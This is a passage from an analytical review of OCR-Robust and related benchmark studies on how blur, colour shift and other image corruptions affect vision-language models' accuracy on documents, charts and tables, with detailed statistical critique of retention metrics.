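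Both models were more accurate with the image than with the transcript, both on clean pages and in the worst condition. The only result that favours the pipelines is GPT-5.1's WCR on OCR2.0, and that ratio is high mainly because the pipeline got so few answers right on clean pages that it had little accuracy to lose.

Replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini-3-Flash, with the same OCR engine, raised the pipeline's accuracy on clean images by 12 points on OCR1.0 and 22 on OCR2.0. Part of the first pipeline's low score therefore came from GPT-5.1, which failed to answer many questions that could be answered from the transcripts. Thinking mode may account for some of the difference, since GPT-5.1 was told to give only the answer.

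The Gemini pipeline's lead over the GPT-5.1 pipeline shrank more on charts, tables and geometry than on text. On OCR1.0, Gemini had 59 more correct answers on clean images and 58 more in the worst condition. On OCR2.0, its lead fell from 74 to 37. Cheng and colleagues call the two pipelines' WCR comparable, which fits OCR1.0 (0.753 for GPT-5.1 and 0.796 for Gemini) but not OCR2.0 (0.805 and 0.665). GPT-5.1's OCR2.0 ratio is imprecise because it is based on only 87 correct answers on clean images, but the gap is too large to call comparable even allowing for that.

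Cheng and colleagues conclude that pipelines are sensitive to transcript quality, but they varied only the language model. Because they used one OCR engine, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, they cannot tell whether the losses come from that engine or from replacing an image with text in general. They acknowledge this and say that a comparison needs several engines. Ideally, it would pair each engine with each language model and score the transcripts as well as the answers.

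Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, compared two OCR systems, each paired with the same language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. They applied a strong Gaussian blur (σ = 5) to every image, then asked 7,000 questions about signs, packaging and printed documents. They tested each OCR system before and after training it on blurred text.

| System | Before blur training | After blur training | CER after training |
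|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR + Qwen2-VL-2B | 32.50% | 42.83% | 42% |
| SA-DBNet and TrOCR + Qwen2-VL-2B | 28.00% | 57.50% | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL, end-to-end | 38.00% | – | – |

Qwen2-VL alone beat both pipelines before their OCR engine was trained on blur, and lost to both afterwards. The second comparison favours the pipelines because Qwen2-VL had no such training. Results from one OCR engine trained in one way are therefore weak evidence about pipelines in general.

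The 57.50% exact-match rate may be unreliable. Vatsi and colleagues report an average ANLS of 0.54 for the same system, but every exact match has an ANLS of 1, so the average cannot be lower than the share of exact matches. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or they use different scoring rules. The reversal between PaddleOCR and the end-to-end model doesn't depend on the 57.50% figure.

Their argument that CER is a poor guide to answers does depend on it, since that argument rests on the system with the higher CER answering more questions correctly. But *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion using clean images. It found only a weak correlation, 0.24, between the word error rate of a model's transcripts and its accuracy when it answered from images. Both papers suggest that a few important characters matter more than the overall number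 of errors. On the receipt, a misspelt shop name could add more to the CER than the misread yoghurt price, yet leave the total correct.

### Step-by-step prompting

Cheng and colleagues tested three open models with OCR-Robust's standard answer-only prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They separately tested models trained to reason at length. They conclude that the chain-of-thought prompt improves accuracy but not worst-case robustness. The table gives all six comparisons between the two prompts, with an arrow from the standard prompt to the chain-of-thought prompt.

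| Model and part | Clean accuracy | WCR | Accuracy in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OCR1.0 | 54.15% → 79.25% | 0.770 → 0.874 | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, OCR1.0 | 49.79% → 79.67% | 0.788 → 0.814 | 39.2% → 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, OCR1.0 | 57.26% → 74.69% | 0.835 → 0.861 | 47.8% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OCR2.0 | 49.39% → 76.06% | 0.632 → 0.594 | 31.2% → 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, OCR2.0 | 49.70% → 70.91% | 0.555 → 0.624 | 27.6% → 44.2% |
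| InternVL3.5-8B, OCR2.0 | 56.67% → 61.82% | 0.631 → 0.652 | 35.8% → 40.3% |

WCR rose in five comparisons and fell in one, from 0.632 to 0.594. That fall is within sampling error. The 95% interval for the 0.632 measured with the standard prompt is 0.560 to 0.708, and ten more correct answers in the worst condition would have prevented the fall.

Most of the rises are also uncertain, since only the one from 0.770 to 0.874 lies outside the interval for the standard prompt. Step-by-step prompting seems to leave retention about the same or slightly better, while accuracy in the worst condition improves for every model on both parts. Cheng and colleagues are right that it doesn't prevent large losses. On OCR2.0, the three models still lost 35% to 41% of their clean accuracy in the worst condition.

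The answer-only prompt also makes the baseline misleading. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it must start with the answer, it has to finish most of the calculation before writing the first digit, with no intermediate results to refer back to. It therefore often gets questions that need long calculations wrong even on clean images, so corruption can't lower its accuracy on them much further.

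In a hypothetical test, half of the questions need two fields and half need six. A model can answer only the two-field questions unless it writes out its working, which lets it answer both kinds whenever it reads the fields correctly. If damage again lowers the chance of reading a field correctly from 99% to 95%, the results are as follows.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged pages | Retention |
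|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49% | 45% | 0.92 |
| Step by step | 96% | 82% | 0.85 |

The model reads equally well under both prompts and answers far more questions with the second, but its retention falls because the additional questions need more fields. WCR may therefore stay stable under step-by-step prompting even when the model improves. Writing out the working could also help a model detect when the prices on a receipt don't match the total, though Cheng and colleagues did not examine this.

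### Wrong answers from correctly read text

Models can lose accuracy on images of text even when they read the text correctly. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. They used black print on a white background and told the models to reason step by step. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to transcribe the image. The main analysis includes only the questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly.

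The most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer in all three formats for 90.7% of these questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 90.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 54.3% and Phi-4 for 14.9%.

To rule out memorisation, van Sprang and colleagues also generated 150 new puzzles, each a set of simple equations using only digits and the letters A to E. Nearly all the models transcribed them almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of five models.

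| Model | Puzzle as text | Puzzle as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.7% | 49.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 14.0% | 33.3% |

van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text. The puzzles support this only weakly, since nine models did better with text and six with images. The inconsistency itself is much clearer. Some of it would probably appear between any two versions of a prompt, given how often answers change when an image shifts by a few pixels. A correct transcription also doesn't prove that the model read the text equally well while solving the puzzle.

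One reason for the difference may be that models write less working when the question is in an image. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text input but only 32 for image input. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy was 93.6% with text and 30.7% with images. Accuracy rose to 94.8% when the model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its transcript in a new prompt, which shows that it could read the problems well enough.

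Sun and colleagues also classified about 4,200 errors by seven models. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to skipped reasoning. Skipped reasoning cannot explain all of van Sprang and colleagues' results, because their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format.

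The gap also depends on the kind of image. On questions about scientific papers, almost all the models Sun and colleagues tested did better with images of the original pages than with the extracted text. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a prompt with pictures of what they describe lowered accuracy much more than replacing them with pictures of the written words.

The two studies seem to disagree about fonts. Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy with images varied by less than two points between fonts, while Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering accuracy the most. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy instead of consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues measured accuracy too. A more likely explanation is that van Sprang and colleagues left out questions whose text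 the model had misread. An unusual font may make text much harder to read without affecting how well a model reasons about text it has read correctly.

Low resolution can affect both reading and reasoning. van Sprang and colleagues tested 1,085 general-knowledge questions in a text version and ten image versions, some with only a quarter of the normal resolution. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in every version for 45.8% of all questions, and for 65.7% when the researchers excluded versions it had misread. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure barely changed, from 60.8% to 61.2%. Misreading explains part of Claude Haiku 4.5's inconsistency, though its score may also have risen because fewer answers had to agree.

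### Separating reading errors from reasoning errors

OCR-Robust scores only final answers, so a wrong total on a blurred receipt could come from a misread price or from faulty addition. An experiment could distinguish these causes by giving the model the true transcript alongside the corrupted image. If the model then answers correctly, the corruption probably kept it from reading something it needed.

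*Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) tested whether models translated text in images better when given a transcript from an OCR tool. Most did, but Qwen2.5-VL performed well without one. OCR transcripts can contain errors, so a similar test on corrupted documents should use the text from the original file or a transcript that a person has checked.

The test also needs clean images with the same transcript, because adding text can change accuracy even when the image is undamaged. *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a plain OCR transcript lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by one to two points on one set of long documents but raised it from 19.7% to 39.9% on another. On the first set, a transcript that preserved headings and tables raised accuracy from 38.9% to 43.5%.

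The full design therefore has four conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Image | Image alone | Image with true transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 84% |
| Corrupted | 60% | 79% |
| Loss from corruption | 20 points | 5 points |

The share of the loss that the transcript removes is

(loss without transcript − loss with transcript) / loss without transcript

Here, the transcript recovers (20 − 5) / 20 = 75% of the points lost to corruption. Comparing only the two scores for the corrupted image would put the recovery at 19 of the 20 points, but four of those are a general benefit that also appears on clean pages.

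The remaining five points could come from information missing from the transcript, such as the height of a bar, or from the damaged image distracting the model from the correct text. The 15 points that disappear may not all be reading errors, because a transcript may also prompt the model to write out more of its working, and corruption may have made it write less.

To check for this, the tester can ask the model to transcribe the corrupted image in a separate prompt and mark the questions where it reads every necessary field correctly. If the model transcribes all three prices on the blurred receipt correctly but gives the wrong total from that image, and it gave the right total from the clean image, the corruption has probably disrupted how it uses the prices. If its transcript shows the yoghurt at 2.85 and its total is 7.23, the cause is almost certainly the misread digit.

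## Why charts and tables lose more than plain documents

The models in OCR-Robust keep less of their accuracy on OCR2.0 (charts, tables and geometry diagrams) than on OCR1.0, which is mostly text. Cheng and colleagues report an average worst-case retention (WCR) of 0.826 on OCR1.0 and 0.676 on OCR2.0. The 18 results they print average 0.828 and 0.685 instead, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

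The gap in average retention is much smaller, with a mean RCR of 0.941 on OCR1.0 and 0.914 on OCR2.0, so the extra damage must be concentrated in a few of the 15 conditions. Cheng and colleagues name color shift, which displaces the red, green and blue channels, as one of the main causes. If the three color-shift conditions each reduced retention by an extra 0.13 on OCR2.0, they would account for the whole difference in mean RCR. Judging by the averages alone, OCR2.0 could therefore be no more fragile than OCR1.0 under the other four corruptions, although its accuracy also falls more steeply under snow.

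Cheng and colleagues' main results show that at most two models lose over 40% of their clean accuracy on OCR2.0 under the strongest color shift, although the paper says "several" do. A model that loses over 40% in any condition has a WCR below 0.6, and only Qwen3-VL-4B (0.555) and its thinking version (0.579) are below that. Another eight systems lose between 35% and 40% in their worst condition.

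The paper gives no separate scores for the charts, tables and geometry diagrams in OCR2.0, so the gap could come mainly from one of the three.

### How damage could break the structure

Cheng and colleagues suggest that structured images depend on fine visual detail, but they don't test this. It could be true in at least four ways.

To find one country's value in a line chart, a model has to look up the country's colour in the legend, find the line of that colour and follow it to the right year. Colour shift, which moves the colour channels relative to each other, can remove that colour. Suppose a horizontal red line two pixels thick lies on a white background. Red and white both have full brightness in the red channel, so the line appears only as a dark strip in the green and blue channels. If the green channel moves up five pixels and the blue channel moves down five, the strips no longer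 overlap. A magenta line and a yellow line, ten pixels apart, then replace the red one.

| Original line | After the channels separate |
|---|---|
| Red | Magenta and yellow |
| Green | Cyan and yellow |
| Blue | Cyan and magenta |
| Black | Cyan, magenta and yellow |

When the colour channels shift in different directions, a chart with one red, one green and one blue line becomes one with six lines in three colours, two of each. A legend square 20 pixels high would still have a red strip ten pixels high across its middle, so it would no longer match the line it identifies. The damage is smaller if the channels move in similar directions, and a shift along a line affects only its ends.

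Color shift destroys little information because each channel moves as a whole. The magenta line still lines up with the magenta copy of the axis, and a program given the offsets could undo almost all of the damage. A model has to interpret the shifted image without that correction.

**Reading a bar against an axis.** If a bar has no printed value, the model has to read two labels on the axis and estimate where the top of the bar falls between them:

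value = *v*₁ + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) × (*h* − *h*₁) / (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the labels, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are their heights in the image, and *h* is the height of the bar's top. Suppose the labels 0 and 100 are 250 pixels apart. A five-pixel error in the bar's height changes the answer by 2. Misreading the 100 as 700 changes the answer for a bar of 50 to 350, and also changes the answers for the other bars that the model reads against that label.

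**Keeping a table cell in its row and column.** A number in a table is useful only with its row and column headings, which may be far away. Each of Qwen3-VL's visual tokens covers 32 × 32 pixels, so if the rows are 20 pixels apart, a token includes parts of at least two rows. Elastic deformation bends the rows, so a cell may end up level with the wrong heading.

Models seem to have difficulty keeping track of rows even when a table is undamaged. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked models to retrieve parts of clean tables by position. Depending on the table's format, Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 70% to 74% of column tasks but only 9% to 11% of row tasks. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the main score requires an exact match and an answer with more cells has more chances to fail.

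Motion blur can merge two thin lines into one. Suppose two black lines, each two pixels thick, have four white pixels between them. OCR-Robust's strongest motion blur, applied at right angles to the lines, averages seven pixels at a time. Two of those seven pixels are black at either line, and three are black midway between them. The lines therefore become a single grey band that is darkest in the middle, where the original was white.

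### CHART NOISe

In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) introduced CHART NOISe, a test of how image damage affects models' answers to questions about charts. They selected 100 complex charts from the ChartQAPro dataset and used ChatGPT and Gemini to write one question for each, correcting the questions where necessary. The questions use a format from the English section of the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam. Each gives five statements about a chart, and the model has to find the false one.

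They applied ten corruptions at severity levels 2 and 4 of ImageNet-C's five. They left out glass blur and snow as unrealistic for charts, so motion blur is the only corruption in both their experiment and OCR-Robust. In a separate test, they covered up to 7% of each chart. One version targeted important areas, such as axis labels and legends, which they located with OCR and a vision model's attention map. The others covered a corner, a continuous block or scattered cells.

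The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100, with corruptions at the higher severity.

| Chart | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Motion blur | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Changed saturation | 60 | 70 | 86 |
| Targeted covering | 60 | 65 | 76 |
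| Other covering (range) | 63–67 | 68–73 | 83–87 |

Blur did the most damage overall, but the models differed widely. Under motion blur, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 fewer correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 fewer. Under JPEG compression, they gave one and three fewer, differences that could be due to chance. The table omits contrast, Gaussian blur and impulse noise because the published results for Claude and Gemini at the higher severity are identical in all three cases, including the number of quality warnings, which may be a copying error.

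Gemini's score under defocus blur is 57% of its score on clean images. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the figure to 44%.

Shin and colleagues describe the models as overconfident because they often answered questions about charts that people could hardly read. They counted how often a model asked for clarification or mentioned poor image quality, but did not measure confidence itself, for example by asking for a probability. Claude gave such responses for 25 charts under strong motion blur, and GPT-4o for 20 under strong defocus blur. The models almost never gave them for noise, compression or colour changes, and often failed to mention that part of a chart was covered.

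A warning can be more useful than an answer. If Claude gave no answer in the 25 cases it flagged, it got 45 of the other 75 right, or 60%. A score of 45% would then understate how reliable its answers were.

The paper also presents CHART NOISe as a test of "prompt reverse inconsistency", in which a model contradicts itself when asked to confirm and then to deny the same statement. For instance, it might list "Sales rose in 2020" both when asked which statements are true and when asked which are false. Measuring this requires both prompts for the same chart, but in the reported experiments Shin and colleagues asked only for the false statement. They give no contradiction rate, so their results don't show whether image damage makes such contradictions more common.

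### Does colour explain the loss?

Changing the saturation had only a mild effect on Gemini and Claude, which suggests that colour is not the main problem. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests on ChartQA, the source of OCR-Robust's charts. Of the ten kinds of visual damage it tested, fading, which weakens colours and contrast, did the least harm. InternVL2 answered 85.1% of questions correctly on clean charts, 72.3% under the strongest fading and 17.8% under the strongest motion blur.

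By one estimate, only 2% of ChartQA questions require accurate colour. At that rate, about three of OCR-Robust's 150 chart questions would need it. Mismatched legends could hardly explain a loss of 35% or more across all of OCR2.0.

The comparison between fading and blur is somewhat uncertain because Moured and colleagues used a different chart for each kind of damage when they tested 42 people to set the severity levels. The question for fading required people to tell a green line from an overlapping purple one, and 75% could not answer it correctly. With an easier question, more people might have answered correctly under stronger fading, so the "hard" level might have been set higher and been harder for the models too.

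Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed colour more directly in *Format Matters*, by replacing the coloured bars in bar charts with patterned ones. They asked 12 open models whether each of 162 scientific claims agreed with a chart. The change lowered the average macro-F1, which gives supported and refuted claims equal weight, from 53.0 to 50.4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell further, from 70.7 to 63.8, so colour does help some models.

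Color shift therefore probably does most of its harm by separating the edges of letters and thin lines, and less by changing their colors. If so, it would be a problem for any image with small print, with or without a chart.

### Other explanations for the gap

Several differences between OCR1.0 and OCR2.0 could produce a gap even if charts and tables were not inherently more fragile.

Questions about charts and tables may require reading more values than questions about plain documents, which gives a model more chances to misread one. If OCR2.0 questions needed twice as many readings on average, the same damage to each reading would lower retention from 0.828 to 0.828², or 0.686, which is almost exactly the average WCR on OCR2.0. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many values each question requires.

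OCR1.0 also has more questions that a model can answer without the image. GPT-5.4 answers about a fifth of OCR1.0 questions this way, compared with a tenth of OCR2.0 questions. Average clean accuracy is 64% on OCR1.0 and 57% on OCR2.0. If 20 percentage points of the OCR1.0 score and 10 of the OCR2.0 score don't depend on the image, and corruption removes a quarter of the rest, retention would be 0.83 on OCR1.0 and 0.79 on OCR2.0. This would explain about a quarter of the gap in WCR, or less if the other models answer fewer questions without the image than GPT-5.4 does.

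Image size may matter more, because OCR-Robust's strongest color shift can leave two color channels ten pixels apart whatever the size of the image. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, ten pixels is less than a third of the height of a 12-point character. On a small chart with labels ten pixels high, the same gap is a full letter height, so a copy of one letter can land on the next. OCR-Robust doesn't report image sizes or letter heights for each type of material. Comparing charts and documents with letters of equal height could test this explanation.

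The results in *CHAOS* suggest that illegible labels are a large part of the problem. Half of its questions come from templates and mostly ask for values printed on the chart. People wrote the other half, which more often require reasoning. At the highest level of corruption, InternVL2's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 40.9% on the template questions and from 75.3% to 36.5% on the human-written ones. The template questions lost 57% of their clean accuracy and the human-written ones lost 52%, so corruption can cause large losses even when a question requires little more than finding and reading a number.

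Charts and tables also have less surrounding text that a model can use to identify an unclear character. Axis labels are an exception, because a model that can read 10, 20 and 40 can work out that the label between 20 and 40 is 30.

A smaller part of the gap comes from the number of questions, because chance lowers WCR more in a smaller test. With the flip rates from the earlier example of this bias, having 330 questions instead of 482 lowers the expected WCR by only about 0.01.

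### What a matched comparison would need

A tester could separate these explanations by asking the same questions about the same data in several forms. Each form below adds a task that the previous one does not require.

| Version | Added task |
|---|---|
| Plain text | None; this checks whether the model can answer at all |
| Image of the data in sentences | Reading characters |
| Image of a table | Matching a cell to its row and column |
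| Chart with printed values | Matching a value to a bar or line |
| Chart without printed values | Estimating values from an axis |

If retention fell sharply between the sentences and the table, the likely cause would be difficulty matching rows and columns. If it fell only when the printed values were removed, the likely cause would be difficulty reading values against the axis. Letters should be the same height in every image, and the tester should scale each corruption to that height. It would also help to count only questions that the model answers correctly in every clean version, and to avoid formats that make guessing easy.

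Existing studies have tested parts of this design, but without corrupting the images. Ahsan and colleagues gave models the same tables as text and as images. Gemini-3-Flash scored 65.7% on HTML text and 65.4% on images made from it, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.4% and 50.3%. These gaps suggest that turning a clean table into an image lowers such models' scores only slightly.

Ho and colleagues compared text tables with charts of the same data. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86.3 with tables and averaged 68.5 across four types of chart. On another dataset, where annotators had written claims for existing charts, the model scored 92.1 with tables and 90.1 with charts. The chart's design or the content of the claims may therefore matter as much as the use of a chart. In a check with 50 claims, one person scored 94.0 with tables and another scored 96.0 with charts.

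The comparison also needs several kinds of question, because the better format can depend on the task. *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) tested models on the same measurements shown as plots and as tables of numbers. For measurements over time, Gemini's accuracy was 61.3% with plots and 74.6% with tables. For brightness at different wavelengths, where the shape of the curve matters, Gemini did better with plots, scoring 57.7% compared with 51.8% with tables.

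## Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

Cheng and colleagues conclude from OCR-Robust that higher clean accuracy does not guarantee stronger robustness. How much this matters for choosing a model depends on what "robustness" means. Someone who scans receipts wants the model that correctly answers the most questions about damaged pages. That could be the model with the best clean accuracy, even if it loses a larger share of its accuracy than other models do.

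### Results for the 18 systems

The table ranks the systems by clean accuracy on OCR1.0. WCR is accuracy in the worst condition divided by clean accuracy, and CRI combines clean accuracy with average and worst-case retention.

| System | OCR1.0 clean | OCR1.0 WCR | OCR1.0 CRI | OCR2.0 clean | OCR2.0 WCR | OCR2.0 CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.71% | 0.920 | 0.901 | 71.52% | 0.860 | 0.845 |
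| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.67% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 78.18% | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking mode | 79.05% | 0.932 | 0.902 | 69.70% | 0.870 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 78.63% | 0.859 | 0.862 | 76.97% | 0.579 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.69% | 0.799 | 0.816 | 71.82% | 0.717 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.82% | 0.826 | 0.831 | 57.27% | 0.640 | 0.698 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 67.84% | 0.867 | 0.821 | 59.70% | 0.711 | 0.716 |
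| PaddleOCR + Gemini-3-Flash | 65.15% | 0.796 | 0.787 | 48.79% | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.86% | 0.794 | 0.775 | 61.52% | 0.650 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.58% | 0.882 | 0.808 | 49.70% | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.26% | 0.835 | 0.766 | 56.67% | 0.631 | 0.683 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.81% | 0.838 | 0.760 | 55.45% | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.15% | 0.770 | 0.722 | 49.39% | 0.632 | 0.660 |
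| PaddleOCR + GPT-5.1 | 52.90% | 0.753 | 0.711 | 26.36% | 0.805 | 0.593 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52.49% | 0.796 | 0.731 | 51.52% | 0.647 | 0.671 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 52.49% | 0.776 | 0.719 | 48.18% | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B | 51.25% | 0.789 | 0.719 | 47.58% | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.79% | 0.788 | 0.714 | 49.70% | 0.555 | 0.615 |

Cheng and colleagues also name Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking among the models they evaluated, but give no results for either.

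They report that closed models lead in overall robustness. This holds for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which has the highest CRI on both parts with or without thinking mode, but not for OpenAI's models. On OCR1.0, four open models have a higher CRI than both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Two of them, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-4-Scout, are within GPT-5.2's 95% interval of 0.790 to 0.836, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, at 0.875, is well above it. On OCR2.0, GPT-5.2's CRI is 0.009 higher than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's, and GPT-5.1's is lower than those of five open models.

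### Accuracy and retention give different answers

The next table shows how clean accuracy correlates with four other measures across the 18 systems. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Average accuracy under corruption is approximately clean accuracy times RCR, the mean retention.

| Clean accuracy compared with | OCR1.0 | OCR2.0 |
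|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under corruption | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy in the worst condition | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Average retention (RCR) | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Worst-case retention (WCR) | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Clean accuracy is a good guide to how many questions a system will answer correctly on damaged images, partly because the systems differ so much in clean accuracy. On OCR2.0, clean accuracy ranges from 26% to 78%, while retention (WCR) ranges only from 0.555 to 0.870. A system with a large lead on clean images therefore usually stays ahead on damaged ones, even if it retains less of its accuracy.

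On OCR1.0, systems with higher clean accuracy also tend to keep a larger share of it under corruption, although GPT-5.2 is a clear exception. On OCR2.0, clean accuracy does not predict the share kept. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion therefore has much better support for charts, tables and geometry diagrams than for documents.

Clean accuracy is least useful for comparing the robustness of systems with similar clean scores. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B each answer 164 of the 330 OCR2.0 questions correctly on clean images. In the worst condition, GPT-5.1 answers 125 correctly and Qwen3-VL-4B answers 91.

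If the 18 systems were independent, the 95% intervals for the two WCR correlations would be about 0.40 to 0.89 on OCR1.0 and −0.45 to 0.48 on OCR2.0. The real uncertainty is greater because the systems are related. Five belong to the Qwen3-VL family and four to InternVL3.5, and Gemini-3-Flash appears three times.

| Systems included | OCR1.0 | OCR2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Without PaddleOCR + GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
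| Without the two end-to-end Gemini entries | 0.60 | −0.39 |
| Without the two Qwen3-VL Thinking models | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Without the Thinking models and PaddleOCR + GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The OCR1.0 correlation is fairly stable, but the OCR2.0 correlation ranges from moderately negative to strongly positive. It is safer to say that a few systems are exceptions to the pattern on OCR2.0 than that accuracy and retention are unrelated there.

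Chance adds slightly to the correlation on OCR1.0. WCR uses the lowest of 15 scores, and a few unlucky answers are a larger share of the total when clean accuracy is low. With the flip rates used earlier to illustrate this bias, a model that corruption doesn't harm would have an expected WCR of about 0.95 at 50% clean accuracy and 0.97 at 80%. The actual values range from 0.753 to 0.932, so chance explains little of the trend.

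### Which differences in retention are reliable

Cheng and colleagues give 95% intervals for ten of the models. The table lists the WCR intervals. The OCR2.0 intervals are probably too narrow.

| Model | OCR1.0 | OCR2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking mode | 0.889–0.964 | 0.807–0.926 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.881–0.950 | 0.793–0.914 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.817–0.947 | 0.699–0.832 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.801–0.914 | 0.616–0.790 |
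| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.774–0.875 | 0.571–0.715 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.759–0.893 | 0.535–0.717 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.745–0.841 | 0.645–0.792 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.724–0.862 | 0.560–0.733 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.718–0.854 | 0.474–0.636 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.696–0.821 | 0.560–0.708 |

GPT-5.2 is 14 points more accurate than GPT-5.1 on clean OCR1.0 images, yet has a lower WCR. Their WCR intervals overlap slightly, but their RCR intervals don't (0.880 to 0.943 for GPT-5.2 and 0.948 to 1.028 for GPT-5.1), so GPT-5.2 very probably loses a larger share of its accuracy on documents. On OCR2.0, chance could explain the difference in WCR.

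This is the clearest case in OCR-Robust of a more accurate model having worse retention. In the worst condition, GPT-5.2 is still more accurate than the other model, by 6 points on OCR1.0 and 14 on OCR2.0.

### The trend in image classification

Researchers have found that image classifiers' clean accuracy is closely related to their accuracy on other data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Among the 78 standard models, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose creators closely followed the original collection process. Every model did worse on the new photographs.

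They argue that a measure of robustness should therefore allow for clean accuracy. They fit a trend line to the standard models and define effective robustness as the distance from that line:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the original data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β gives the accuracy the trend predicts on the new data. A model on the trend line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

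A training method could raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new data after applying the method:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

A useful method should improve both measures.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found similar trends across more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of data. They also tested corruptions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, a straight-line fit to clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation between models in accuracy on foggy images (R² = 0.99). R² was 0.94 for changed brightness but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. The trend failed completely on tissue samples, where models that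 were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on samples from a new one.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such trends occur. Suppose that the images of each class form a round cloud of points, and that moving to new data multiplies the distance between two clouds by α and their width by γ. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

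Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α / γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. All such classifiers fall on nearly the same line because the change affects them in the same way. If the clouds are stretched rather than round, adding equal noise in every direction changes their shape, and classifiers that rely on different directions no longer lose accuracy at the same rate. As the theory predicts, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

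*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can also make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

### Effective robustness in OCR-Robust

The classification results concern accuracy, while the findings on OCR-Robust concern retention, so they don't contradict each other. With the log-odds scaling that Taori and colleagues use, a straight line through the 18 systems explains 96% of the variation in worst-condition accuracy on OCR1.0 and 74% on OCR2.0. The fit for documents is about as close as many of those in image classification, but the fit for charts, tables and diagrams is looser.

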